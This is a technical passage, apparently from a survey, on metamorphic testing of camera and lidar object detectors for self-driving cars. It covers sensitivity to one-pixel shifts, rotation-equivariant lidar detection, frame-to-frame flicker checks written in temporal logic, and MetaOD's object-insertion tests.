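### Why a one-pixel shift changes the output

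A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the responses do too, so a network made only of such layers would satisfy the relation for shifts. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) cites this property as the reason detectors can find objects at positions that never occurred in training.

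Most networks also downsample, keeping only some of the responses to save computation. Zhang illustrates the effect with a row of eight values, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. A common kind of downsampling takes the larger value of each successive pair, which gives 0 1 0 1. If the row is first shifted by one position, the pairs change and the result is 1 1 1 1. A shift of two positions would only move the original result along by one place.

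In general, the output moves exactly with the image only if the shift is a multiple of the network's total downsampling factor. Azulay and Weiss give this factor as 60 in each direction for the classifier InceptionResNetV2, so exact equivariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Detectors also downsample, and they predict on coarse grids. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that YOLOv10n, a small detector for images of 640 × 640 pixels, uses grids with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. A one-pixel shift can move an object's centre into the next cell, where the network computes its prediction from different feature values. Many detectors start from anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes at every grid position. During training, a one-pixel shift can change whether an anchor counts as an example of an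 object or of background.

Image borders are another cause. Where a filter extends past the edge of the picture, the program usually fills the gap with zeros. According to studies that Manfredi and Wang cite, these zeros can give later layers information about an object's position in the picture. That can help in training, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and the sky at the top, but it makes the output depend on position. Some normalisation layers, which rescale a network's intermediate values, also make the output depend on position. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* proves that these layers preserve equivariance to whole-pixel shifts only if their learned scaling is the same at every position, and the 2025 paper confirms this by measurement.

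A tester can separate some of these causes by shifting an image 32 pixels on a black canvas. That shift is a whole number of cells on all three of YOLOv10n's grids, so downsampling cannot explain any remaining difference, which must come from the borders or another position-dependent step.

Finally, a small drop in score can push a box below the confidence threshold and remove it from the output. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, includes a rule to bridge such gaps, because the score of a still-visible object can drop below the threshold for a frame.

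### How much the output changes

Azulay and Weiss tested six ready-made classifiers on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet. In one test they cropped two squares from each photograph, the second shifted by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel. The first test changed the top answer of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 in 5% to 14% of cases, and the second in 11% to 29%. A person could not see the difference between the two images in either test.

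The shrunken photographs produced more changes because they were less like the training photographs. When the photograph on the canvas was almost the expected input size, shifting or resizing it by one pixel changed the networks' answer about 10% of the time. Azulay and Weiss conclude that training on randomly cropped photographs teaches a network to tolerate shifts only in pictures similar to its training pictures.

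To fix this, Zhang blurs the responses slightly before downsampling. In his toy example, the two results become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much closer together. On ImageNet, the strongest blur made ResNet50's answers 2.1 percentage points more consistent, and the blurred versions were 0.7 to 0.9 points more accurate.

Blurring is only a partial remedy. Azulay and Weiss found that blurred networks still changed their prediction in about 15% of cases when the photograph was small and on a black canvas. They blame the non-linear steps between filters. In their example, two rows of zeros, each with a single 1 but in positions one place apart, become 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0 after blurring and downsampling. These have the same sum, but if the next step sets everything up to 5 to zero, nothing is left of the first row, while the second still contains a 6. A network that does not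 downsample avoids the problem. They trained one on tiny images, and it gave the same prediction at every position with about the same accuracy as a normal network, but larger images would need too much computation.

Manfredi and Wang applied the test to detectors. They placed each of COCO's validation photographs on a black canvas in four positions, no more than one pixel apart in each direction. They then searched for the combination of positions, one per photograph, that gave the highest AP for the whole set, and the combination that gave the lowest. They counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5.

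| Detector | AP without a shift | Worst positions | Best positions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7% | 53.9% | 59.0% | 5.1 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0% | 55.7% | 62.1% | 6.4 points |
| CenterNet | 53.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 8.1 points |

A user who moved every photograph by one pixel would see smaller differences than these, because the search used the labels to pick the best and worst version of each photograph. The unshifted score lies roughly halfway between the two. Individual outputs do change, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. In one example, the same animal is labelled an elephant in one version and a cow in the other. Drifting boxes can explain little of the difference in scores, since Borji found that a drift of one pixel hardly affects AP at a cut-off of 0.5. Most of it must come from objects that the detector missed, falsely detected,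 relabelled or scored differently.

As with Zhou and Sun's added points, an object that appears in only one of the two outputs means a mistake in one of them. The table does not show how often this happens at the confidence threshold a car would use, because AP also counts boxes with low scores. Larger shifts gave larger differences. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, RetinaNet's best and worst AP on 100 photographs were 21.5 points apart, but part of that gap comes from searching 256 versions of each photograph instead of four.

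Manfredi and Wang also tested possible causes. Blurring before downsampling reduced the difference for Faster R-CNN from 6.4 to 4.6 points. For RetinaNet they report a reduction from 5.1 to 3.4, but the best and worst scores they list are 7.2 points apart, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint. Giving CenterNet an output grid as fine as the input image reduced its difference only from 8.1 to 7.6, which suggests that the coarse grid is a minor cause in that detector. On aerial photographs, which have no natural top or centre, the three detectors still differed by 4.8 to 5.8 points after retraining. CenterNet was the only one trained on randomly cropped photographs, and it was the most sensitive of the three on COCO.

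These detectors date from 2015 to 2019, and newer ones may behave differently. The nearest recent measurement is for a classifier. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, by shifting ImageNet photographs by random amounts. The network's predicted class stayed the same in 91.4% of cases for whole-pixel shifts and 89.8% for half-pixel shifts. A version redesigned to avoid downsampling errors raised both figures above 99%, at almost the same accuracy (81.8% against 82.0%). Sensitivity to shifts is therefore largely avoidable in a classifier, but this may not carry over to detectors, which also have to place boxes and apply a threshold.

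### Lidar detectors designed to turn with the scan

Lidar detectors often divide space into small three-dimensional cells called voxels and apply filters to them. The filters handle shifts much as they do in photographs, but a rotated car fills a different pattern of voxels, and the filters do not rotate with it. Developers usually address this by training detectors on rotated and mirrored scans. *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the relation into the detector. The detector, TED, makes six copies of each scan, using three rotations with and without mirroring, and applies the same filters to all of them.

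Processing six copies separately to the end would be slow, so TED merges them in two stages. It first flattens each copy's results into a map seen from above, turns the maps back so they line up, and keeps the largest value at every position. A network proposes boxes from this single map. For each proposed box, TED then collects the values at corresponding points inside the box from the six sets of detailed results and combines them into one description, which it uses to correct the box.

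If TED's three rotations are 0, 120 and 240 degrees, turning the scan by 120 degrees produces the same copies in a different order, which does not change the largest value at each position. The boxes should therefore turn with the scan, apart from small errors from aligning the maps. If the tester turns the scan by 10 degrees instead, all the copies are new and the guarantee no longer holds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that TED is not strictly equivariant, because it uses only a few rotations and its voxels have a fixed size.

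On KITTI's validation scans, TED raised the AP for cars of moderate difficulty to 87.91%, from 85.29% for the detector it was based on. Of the 2.62-point gain, 0.43 came from a new way of creating training examples and the rest from the equivariant design. TED needed about twice the memory of the original detector and processed 11 scans a second on one graphics card, compared with 25 for the original. That is just fast enough for a lidar that sweeps ten times a second. The lidar-only version still has the highest 3D score for cars in the KITTI comparison in *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review of detectors for self-driving cars.

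A higher AP does not prove that the boxes turn correctly. Wu and colleagues also turned and mirrored the test scans in six ways and found that TED's scores varied less than the original detector's. If TED applies those same six changes internally, the test covered the cases where its design works best. Matching individual boxes after turns of, say, 5 or 10 degrees would be a harder test.

Turning a scan about the lidar's axis is the safest of these changes, because each point keeps its distance from the sensor. The result looks much like what the lidar would record if the car turned on the spot. This is not true of a camera. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* gives the example of a half turn, for which no equivariance exists because the camera then faces the other way. Even with lidar, a large turn can move objects out of the area a detector covers. Detectors trained on KITTI, for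 example, usually process only the area ahead of the car, because its labels include only objects in view of the front camera.

Shifting a scan is less realistic. A car moved from 10 to 20 metres away keeps all its points, but a real lidar would return only about a quarter as many at 20 metres. If the detector then misses the car, it may be reacting to a pattern that no lidar produces. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they moved nearby cars further away to create training examples. They kept only one point for each small range of directions, to match the lidar's resolution, and sometimes removed part of the car as if something were in front of it. A tester could thin out a shifted scan in the same way.

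Scaling a scan about the sensor keeps the points on the lidar's beams but makes every car larger and the road lower. At a factor of 1.1, a lidar mounted 1.7 metres above the road appears to be almost 1.9 metres above it. Wu and colleagues left scaling out of TED because it is much rarer in practice and would have added computation. Moving the points without moving the map would also be an unfair test of a system like Apollo, because its map filter could then treat obstacles on the road as being beside it.

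## From 2018: Consistency of detections from one video frame to the next

Manfredi and Wang shifted their photographs themselves, but a camera on a moving car produces shifted images as it drives, ten or more a second. A detector that is sensitive to small shifts may find a car in one frame, lose it in the next and find it again in the one after, which engineers call flicker. To satisfy the metamorphic relation that forbids flicker, a detector that finds an object in frames t−1 and t+1 must also find it in frame t, with the same class and in a plausible position.

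### Predicting the missing box

To check this automatically, a tester needs to know where the missing box should have been. Suppose the detector finds an object in frame s and next finds it in frame e. If b(s) and b(e) are the two boxes, the simplest prediction for a frame t between them is a point on the straight line from one to the other:

b(t) = b(s) + (t − s) / (e − s) × (b(e) − b(s)).

The relation requires every frame t between s and e to have a detection of the same class whose IoU with b(t) is above some cut-off. It applies only if e − s is at most K, because after a long gap the second box may belong to a different object.

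For example, a lidar on a parked car sweeps ten times a second while another car approaches at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), coming 1.5 metres closer with each sweep. The detector finds the approaching car 40 metres away in frame 10, misses it in frames 11, 12 and 13, and finds it 34 metres away in frame 14. The formula puts the missing cuboids at 38.5, 37 and 35.5 metres, and the tester records three violations. With K = 2, which is the rule for frames t−1 and t+1, the tester would record none, because no missed frame has detections in both adjacent frames. K must be at least 4 to expose this gap.

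A monitor on board a moving car can't wait for frame 14, so it has to predict from earlier frames, for example by assuming that the other car keeps the speed it had between frames 9 and 10. If that car brakes at 6 metres per second squared from frame 10 on, the prediction for frame 13 is off by 27 centimetres, and the IoU for a car 4.5 metres long is still 0.89. Without a motion model, the cuboid from frame 10 has an IoU of only 0.5 with the car's true position one sweep later, and by frame 13 the two no longer overlap.

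### A follow-up input that nobody edited

In an ordinary metamorphic test, the tester makes the follow-up input and so knows what changed. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) does this while a small robot car is driving. It mirrors each camera image, runs the steering network again and checks that the steering angle is reversed. In the video test, the follow-up input is the next frame. Because the frames are unedited, a violation can't be an artefact of editing, and any recorded drive can serve as test data. But the tester has to estimate what changed between frames, and a wrong estimate looks the same as a wrong detection.

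A violation also doesn't show which frame's output is wrong. The detector may have missed a real car in frame t or reported a non-existent one in frames t−1 and t+1. Detection in two of the three frames makes a miss more likely but does not prove it. Some of the flicker may be unrelated to the change of frame, since detectors such as PointRCNN can give different results on identical input. Running the detector repeatedly on the same frame, as a control, would show how much of the flicker this explains.

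*MARMOT* combines the scores of several past frames so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm. A flicker test cannot do this, because its purpose is to detect single odd frames.

### Finding missed cars with a tracker

In *Failing to Learn* (2017; final journal version 2018), Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues used the relation to search unlabelled video for cars that a detector had missed. They preferred it to mirroring because a detector can process a photograph and its mirror image together and merge the results, which removes the disagreement, whereas a detector that sees one frame at a time cannot use the next frame.

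Their method relies on a tracker, a program that links detections across frames and can often follow a patch of the image when the detector reports nothing there. In every frame, they paired the tracker's boxes with the detector's to maximize total overlap, and accepted only pairs with an IoU of at least 0.5. They treated any unpaired tracker box as a suspected miss by the detector.

Some suspected misses are not real, because a tracker may draw two boxes for one car or a box that fits badly. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify the real misses. It used twelve measurements, including the position and size of the suspect box and the number, overlap and confidence of the boxes around it. The overlap and confidence of neighbouring tracks were the most useful, while the length of the track hardly mattered.

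They tested three camera detectors trained on simulated street scenes. For the tracker and the classifier, they generated 104 video sequences with a game engine, which also supplied the labels, and used 12 for training and 92 for testing. They then tested the whole system on KITTI's real recordings. The table gives the AP for sorting suspected misses into real and false ones, first when every suspected miss counts as real and then when the classifier ranks them.

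| Detector | Game video, all suspects | Game video, classifier | KITTI, all suspects | KITTI, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 44% | 77% | 65% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 85% | 71% | 92% |
| RRC | 67% | 86% | 87% | 94% |

If every violation has the same score, AP is the share of violations that are real faults. On that assumption, more than half of SSD's violations on the game video were false alarms, compared with about one in eight for RRC on KITTI. RRC was the best of the three detectors and SSD the worst, so a violation is better evidence of a fault when the detector is good. One reason is that a weak detector reports more cars that do not exist. When the detector stops reporting such a car, the tracker may keep following it, and the method then counts the detector's correct output as a miss.

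The 94% recall for RRC covers only the real misses among the suspects, so it excludes missed cars that never produced a track. The effect on the detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is a better guide. When Ramanagopal and colleagues added the recovered cars to the detections on KITTI, F1 rose from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC. The method found real misses, but either there were few of them or it left many unfound.

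They also ran it on recordings from Oxford that had no labels for cars. Several junctions had about twice as many suspected misses per frame as similar junctions on the same route. Without labels, nobody can tell how many of these were real, but a developer could use a map of them to decide which recordings to label first.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

The relation about frames t−1 and t+1 is one of many that a tester might want to check. Another might concern only cyclists, or allow a few frames for an object to acquire a class. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The usual versions describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle, whereas the number of detected objects changes from frame to frame. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems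 for Automated Vehicles*, credit Dokhanchi and colleagues with a logic for this case, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), in 2018. The patent *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023) contains this formula:

□ x. ∀id@x. ((C(x, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □ y. ((x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6)))

Here □ means "always", x and y are frame numbers, id stands for an object, C is the class the detector gave it and P is the confidence. The formula means that whenever the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it must report the same object as a cyclist in each of the next five frames, with a confidence above 0.6. The monitor returns a number instead of a yes or no. If the lowest confidence in those five frames is 0.65, that part of the rule holds with a margin of 0.05. If the cyclist is missing from any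 of those frames, the margin is minus infinity.

The inventors tried the formula on a KITTI recording of a drive behind a cyclist, using a detector called SqueezeDet. The formula failed because SqueezeDet reported a pedestrian in the cyclist's place in frames 84 and 85. *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, 2021), a summary of the project, therefore gives a relaxed rule that also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was, and the recording satisfies it. Whether the relaxation is safe depends on the rest of the car's software, which may use different models to predict the paths of cyclists and pedestrians. Hekmatnejad and colleagues attribute the Uber crash in Tempe partly to inconsistent classification. They say several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the system could not predict her path because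 it did not settle on one class for her.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended TQTL to compare the positions and overlaps of boxes, naming the extension Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). They list SqueezeDet's output for six consecutive KITTI frames, 0.04 seconds apart in their example. The next table shows SqueezeDet's two boxes for one cyclist, a large one and a narrower one inside it that probably surrounds only the rider's body.

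| Frame | Large box | Narrow box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist, 0.75 | Pedestrian, 0.63 |
| 1 | Cyclist, 0.57 | none |
| 2 | Pedestrian, 0.65 | none |
| 3 | Cyclist, 0.59 | Pedestrian, 0.72 |
| 4 | none | Pedestrian, 0.80 |
| 5 | Cyclist, 0.62 | Pedestrian, 0.68 |

Averaging the large boxes of frames 1 and 3 gives a predicted box for frame 2. SqueezeDet's box in frame 2 has an IoU of 0.78 with the prediction, so the box is in the right place and only the label is wrong. In frame 4 the large box is missing. The narrow box lies entirely inside the predicted one, but their IoU is only 0.46, so at a cut-off of 0.5 even a tester who ignored classes would record a miss. The TQTL formula already fails in frame 1, where the class is right but the confidence has dropped to 0.57. Some box covers the rider in all six frames, which would be enough for a planner that only has to avoid people but not for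 one that predicts the rider's path.

Some rules don't need a special logic. A programmer can write an ordinary function that keeps a list of recent objects and raises an alarm when one disappears and returns within K frames. Machine-learning engineers call such functions model assertions. They can also check a single frame, for example by flagging a pedestrian box that lies almost entirely inside a cyclist box, as in frames 0, 3 and 5. Code is easier to write than a formula and can use any information the programmer has. However, a tool can automatically work out in advance how much time and memory a formula with a limited time span will need, which nobody can do for an arbitrary function.

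Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built such a tool, which checks formulas while a car is driving. They connected it to a driving simulator, the detector YOLO and a tracker, and timed it on two rules. Each check took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten, far less than the tenth of a second between lidar sweeps. They do not report how often YOLO broke the rules.

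One of the two rules also has a mistake in its formula. The rule is meant to require that an object's box overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%. As printed, the formula requires that the previous frame contain some object that, *if* it is the same one, overlaps enough. Any different object meets this condition, because the overlap requirement applies only to the same object. The formula can therefore fail only when the previous frame contained no other object, so a car whose box jumped across a busy street would pass.

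### Where false alarms come from

The rule for frames t−1 and t+1 rarely raises a false alarm when an object leaves the picture or passes behind a van, because the object does not usually return in the next frame. Rules with a longer gap are more prone to false alarms. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian who passes behind a lamp post may be hidden for two or three frames, as long as the gap in the example of the approaching car.

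*PerceMon* ignores objects close to the edge of the picture. It also requires any object detected with a confidence above 0.8 to have been detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. This rule would raise a false alarm whenever a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car and the detector correctly recognises them at once.

STPL can express occlusion more directly. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule that if a confidently detected object vanishes away from the edges of the picture, the box of another object must overlap it just before or just after. The rule allows real occlusions, but it also lets real misses through in a crowd, where almost every box overlaps another. To see whether KITTI's human labels for largely hidden objects were consistent, they applied the rule to the labels as if they were a detector's output, and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 recordings.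 In one 390-image recording, the rule flagged three frames in which a car's "largely occluded" label conflicted with the other occlusion labels. A test that uses such labels to decide which disappearances are legitimate will repeat their errors.

Mistaken identities are another source of error. All these rules depend on matching boxes that belong to the same object from one frame to the next, and for the TQTL monitor the objects were matched by hand to ensure this. In the STPL example, the number 3 belongs to a pedestrian near the right of the picture in frame 2 and to the rider's narrow box in frame 3, so a pedestrian appears to jump 370 pixels in 0.04 seconds. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest avoiding identities by looking for any later box of the same class that overlaps the original one. That works only if the frame rate is high enough for an object's boxes to overlap from frame to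 frame, and it can still confuse two people who walk past each other.

The developer decides how many missed frames to tolerate. Fainekos and colleagues ask two related questions, for how many frames a system may misclassify an object and how long it should keep tracking a hidden one.

### Testing trackers and detectors with a memory

To test a tracker itself, the tester can apply one change to a whole video, such as mirroring every frame, and expect mirrored tracks. The tracker may number the objects differently the second time, so the tester has to compare only which boxes it linked to each other.

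Changes to the order or number of frames need more care. Many trackers report an object only after several detections in a row. If the tester plays a video backwards, such a tracker misses the last few frames of each object's appearance instead of the first few, so the two sets of tracks differ even though the tracker is working correctly. Removing every second frame should leave the tracks in the remaining frames unchanged, but the approaching car would move 3 metres between frames, and its IoU with its previous position would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. A tracker that links boxes by overlap may fail at that frame rate but be adequate at the normal one.

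Ayerdi and colleagues point out that when a monitor feeds an altered image to a model with memory, the model's internal state must be saved beforehand and restored afterwards, or the altered image will affect the next real output. For a tracker, the safe procedure is to run the original and altered videos separately from the start.

Some recent lidar detectors use past sweeps as well as the current one. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, compared nine detectors that use between 1 and 32 sweeps at a time. One of them, CenterPoint, had an mAP of 65.7% on the Waymo driving recordings with one sweep and 69.1% with four. Past sweeps should help such a detector keep detecting a car that briefly returns few points, so its detections may flicker less, although *ATLAS* does not measure this.

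### Errors that stay the same

Many faults stay the same from frame to frame, so the relation does not detect them. For example, no pair of outputs disagrees if a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, always labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, or always places a car's box a metre too far to the left.

In *ATLAS*, Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses a laser to feed false points into a lidar, so that a non-existent vehicle appears 15 to 20 metres ahead for 32 sweeps, or about 3.2 seconds. A detector that reports the false vehicle throughout satisfies the rule. The rule in *PerceMon* could flag only the vehicle's first appearance. In a second simulation, the attacker erased the points of a real car. The simulated device did not work in every sweep, so the car could reappear now and then, and a rule with a long enough K would detect some of the gaps. Detectors with better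 scores on ordinary recordings tended to resist the erasures better but were more likely to report the false vehicles. Zhang and colleagues trace this to a common training method that pastes recorded objects into other scans.

A detector can have a low violation rate because it rarely detects anything. Suppose a detector finds a certain pedestrian in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The probability that a frame is a miss between two hits is p²(1 − p), which is 4.5% for p = 0.95 and 0.9% for p = 0.1. The detector that misses the pedestrian in 90% of frames therefore breaks the rule a fifth as often. Real misses are not independent, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next, and this makes the problem worse. Violation rates should therefore be used to rank detectors only alongside a measure of how much they find.

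Tracking also doesn't reveal when a detection is late, because a tracker has nothing to follow until the detector first finds the object. Ramanagopal and colleagues describe a car that pulls out of a driveway from behind a hedge, which the detector doesn't find until ten frames later, when a collision may already have happened. With a recording, a tester could run the tracker backwards from the first detection until the car disappears behind the hedge, which would expose the ten missed frames. This still requires the detector to find the car at least once.

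Ramanagopal and colleagues also compared the left and right images of a stereo pair, whose viewpoints differ slightly, by shifting each box from one image to its expected place in the other. With RRC on KITTI, the comparison over time predicted 1,335 misses and the stereo comparison 1,509, with only 493 in common, so about two thirds of the stereo predictions were new. But the stereo comparison still cannot find every miss, because both images go through the same detector. If the detector has never learned to recognise a pedestrian's appearance, it will miss that pedestrian in both images and in every later frame.

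## From 2019: Inserting objects into photographs to test camera detectors

A flickering detector loses a car although little in the scene has changed. A detector can also lose an object in a still photograph when someone pastes a different object elsewhere in the picture. MetaOD, a testing tool that Wang developed with Zhendong Su, searches for such cases. Their 2019 preprint reports that pasting in an object changed the detector's output for the rest of the picture in 38,345 of 292,206 test images (13.1%).

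### How MetaOD makes and checks a test

MetaOD applies Wang's relation for pasted objects. It ignores the new object's box and requires the other boxes to score an mAP of 100% against the source output. Suppose the source output contains four chairs and a table, and after the paste the detector finds only three of the chairs. AP is then 75% for chairs and 100% for tables, so mAP is 87.5% and MetaOD records a failure. Losing one chair out of forty would also be a failure. The criterion tolerates small shifts in the boxes, which is one reason *TigAug* also uses mAP to compare outputs.

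This check can miss false detections. Many programs that compute mAP, including COCO's own, average only over the classes that occur in the ground truth. If inserting an object makes the detector report a kite in a picture whose source output had none, such a program ignores the kite and mAP stays at 100%. Comparing the two lists box by box would catch the error.

To make the test images, MetaOD cuts objects out of photographs and keeps them in a pool. For each photograph under test, it selects objects from the pool that resemble those already in the picture, so a street scene should receive another car, for example. It measures resemblance with an image hash, a short code that is similar for similar pictures. In one common version, a program shrinks a picture to 8 × 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others. Two pictures whose codes differ in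 only a few of the 64 digits look roughly alike.

MetaOD then resizes the object and places it where it overlaps no other object, since a detector may reasonably miss a half-covered chair. Finally, it moves the object towards the centroid, the average position of the objects already in the picture.

Wang and Su tested this last step in a pilot on 50 photographs, making 14,850 images with random placement and 14,850 with guided placement. Random placement produced 1,454 errors (9.8%) and guided placement produced 2,529 (17.0%). Finding more errors with the same number of images saves money if a commercial service charges per image. But the error rate from guided placement does not estimate how often an extra object in a real scene would disturb a detector.

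### Results for eight detectors

The main study covered four commercial detection services and four ready-made models from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Failure rates ranged from 10.5% to 15.6% across detectors. Manual checks of some failures found only recognition failures, in which the detector had missed an object, and no wrong labels or misplaced boxes.

These rates are per image, and an image with more objects gives a detector more chances to lose one. COCO's validation photographs contain about seven objects each. If a detector reported seven objects in every image and each had an independent 2% chance of disappearing, 13.2% of images would produce a failure. A detector's failure rate may therefore be low simply because it reports few objects.

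Wang and Su presented MetaOD at a software engineering conference in September 2020, under the title *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*. The conference abstract mentions the same four services and four models as the preprint and repeats its retraining result. It reports "tens of thousands of detection failures", which is consistent with the preprint's 38,345. It omits the preprint abstract's claim that MetaOD is the first metamorphic testing system for object detectors.

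### Why a pasted object can affect a distant one

An earlier experiment gives some idea of the causes. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of COCO photographs along their labelled outlines and pasted them into other photographs at many positions. When they moved an elephant around a living room, the detector sometimes missed it and once labelled it a chair. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book that the elephant did not touch, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

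They then measured the effect on 29 photographs, moving the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels. At each position, they paired old and new boxes of the same class, added up the IoUs of the pairs and divided by the number of boxes in the longer list, leaving out one box for the pasted object. They counted a position as affected if the result fell below a cut-off.

| Positions counted | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.95 | Cut-off 0.99 |
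|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other box | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other box | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

At the looser cut-offs, most of the effect comes from the pasted object covering other objects, but some remains when it covers nothing. MetaOD avoids overlap, so its results are best compared with the bottom row. If a picture has five objects and the detector stops finding one, the result is 4/5 = 0.8, which counts as a failure only at the two strictest cut-offs. At 0.95, 9% of positions were affected, close to the 9.8% for random placement in MetaOD's pilot. The agreement may be a coincidence, because that cut-off also counts drifting boxes and the two experiments used different photographs.

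The score leaves out one box on the assumption that the detector found the pasted object. If the detector misses that object and invents another, the score leaves out the invented box instead and does not fall.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the main cause is interference between features, the intermediate values from which the network computes its answer. Each value depends on a large area of the picture, often much larger than the object. They demonstrated this with a partly hidden cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled a zebra:

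- Blacking out everything outside the cat's box left the label as "zebra".
- Blacking out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat as well changed it to "cat".
- Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog".

The last step shows that pixels outside a box can change its label. This is direct evidence of the mechanism, but only for one cat that was already hard to recognise. The claim that interference explains most of the failures is a conjecture.

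Another possible cause is non-maximum suppression, in which a detector deletes candidate boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, to leave one box per object. Suppose a parked car spans columns 100 to 200 and the tester pastes a smaller car at 205 to 260. If the detector also proposes one wide box from 100 to 260, the IoU between that box and the parked car's box is 100/160, or 0.63. With a suppression cut-off of 0.5, the detector deletes the parked car's box if the wide one scores higher. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such deletions could spread, because when one box disappears, a neighbour that it had suppressed returns and may suppress another.

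If an object's score is already close to the confidence threshold, either mechanism can make the detector lose the object by lowering its score slightly. Comparing the lost objects' scores before and after the paste would show whether most of the failures MetaOD found are of this kind.

The pasted object itself may also be abnormal, because cutting along an outline leaves abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs, and a network trained on photographs may react to them unpredictably. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this explanation and another, that the combination of objects may be strange, such as an elephant in a living room. To test the effect of strange combinations, they copied objects to other places within the same photograph and still saw new errors. For example, the detector labeled a cow's foot as a remote control when it was near a television. This does not rule out the first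 explanation, because the copies have the same abrupt edges.

### Whether the failures are faults

As with Zhou and Sun's lidar points, if an object other than the pasted one appears in only one of the two outputs, one output is wrong, because the paste covers nothing else in the picture. But the test treats the source output as correct without checking it, so a false detection that disappears after the paste counts as a missed object, even though the second output is better. Some pictures also have no clear answer, for example when two people would label a blurred shape in the background differently.

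A tester can reduce the influence of the threshold by using two thresholds instead of one. For example, MetaOD could record a failure only if an object scores at least 0.7 in the source output and nothing above 0.3 remains in its place afterwards. It would then report fewer but more serious failures. The cyclist formula in the flicker tests uses the same idea, requiring 0.7 in one frame and only 0.6 in the next.

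The pasted edges are harder to deal with. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) argues that a detector's failure on an image that looks unreal to people may be poor evidence of its ability. MetaOD partly addresses this by choosing similar objects and resizing them to make the picture look natural. It also ignores the box for the pasted object, so a detector that misses a crude cut-out still passes if the other boxes stay the same. The pilot is some evidence against edges as the cause of the errors, because guided placement produced 1.7 times as many errors as the other kind, although both used cut-outs with the same kind of edges. But edges closer to other objects may interfere more with detecting those objects, so the pilot does not rule edges out.

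A better control would be to paste in something that has edges but is not an object. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) does this to test detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. It places white and grey ovals in street scenes, because a detector that reports an oval as an object is probably reacting to its sharp outline. A tester using MetaOD would instead check whether the ovals make the detector miss other objects. If they did so as often as pasted cars, the failures would have little to do with cars.

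Wang and Su also argue that the failures are useful because retraining a model on images that had caused errors raised its mAP from 9.3 to 10.5, a relative gain of 13%. The model was weak compared with the five TensorFlow detectors that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, which had mAPs of 21 to 43 on COCO, and a weak model can improve with almost any additional training. To show that the failures caused the gain, a tester would have to retrain the same model on an equal number of pasted images that caused no error. Shetty et al. (2020), in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, altered the appearance of a single object in each picture rather than pasting one in, and retraining with such images improved their detector on three datasets.

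### Placing a car at the right size

The right size for a car pasted into a road photograph depends on its position in the scene. If a level camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the roof of a car 1.5 metres tall always lines up with the horizon. A car whose wheels are 100 pixels below the horizon must be 100 pixels tall, and one whose wheels are 50 pixels below it must be 50 pixels tall. A tool that only matches the size of other objects in the picture can easily make a car too small in the foreground or too large in the distance.

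The 3D-reconstruction method avoids this by estimating the vanishing point, where the parallel edges of the road appear to meet. It builds 3D models of vehicles from real photographs and adds them to empty spaces in the scene. Its experiment uses 500 driving photographs from the Apollo dataset. Other tools insert objects into lidar scans, and Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, insert them to test systems that use both cameras and lidar.

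### Changing the background or removing the object

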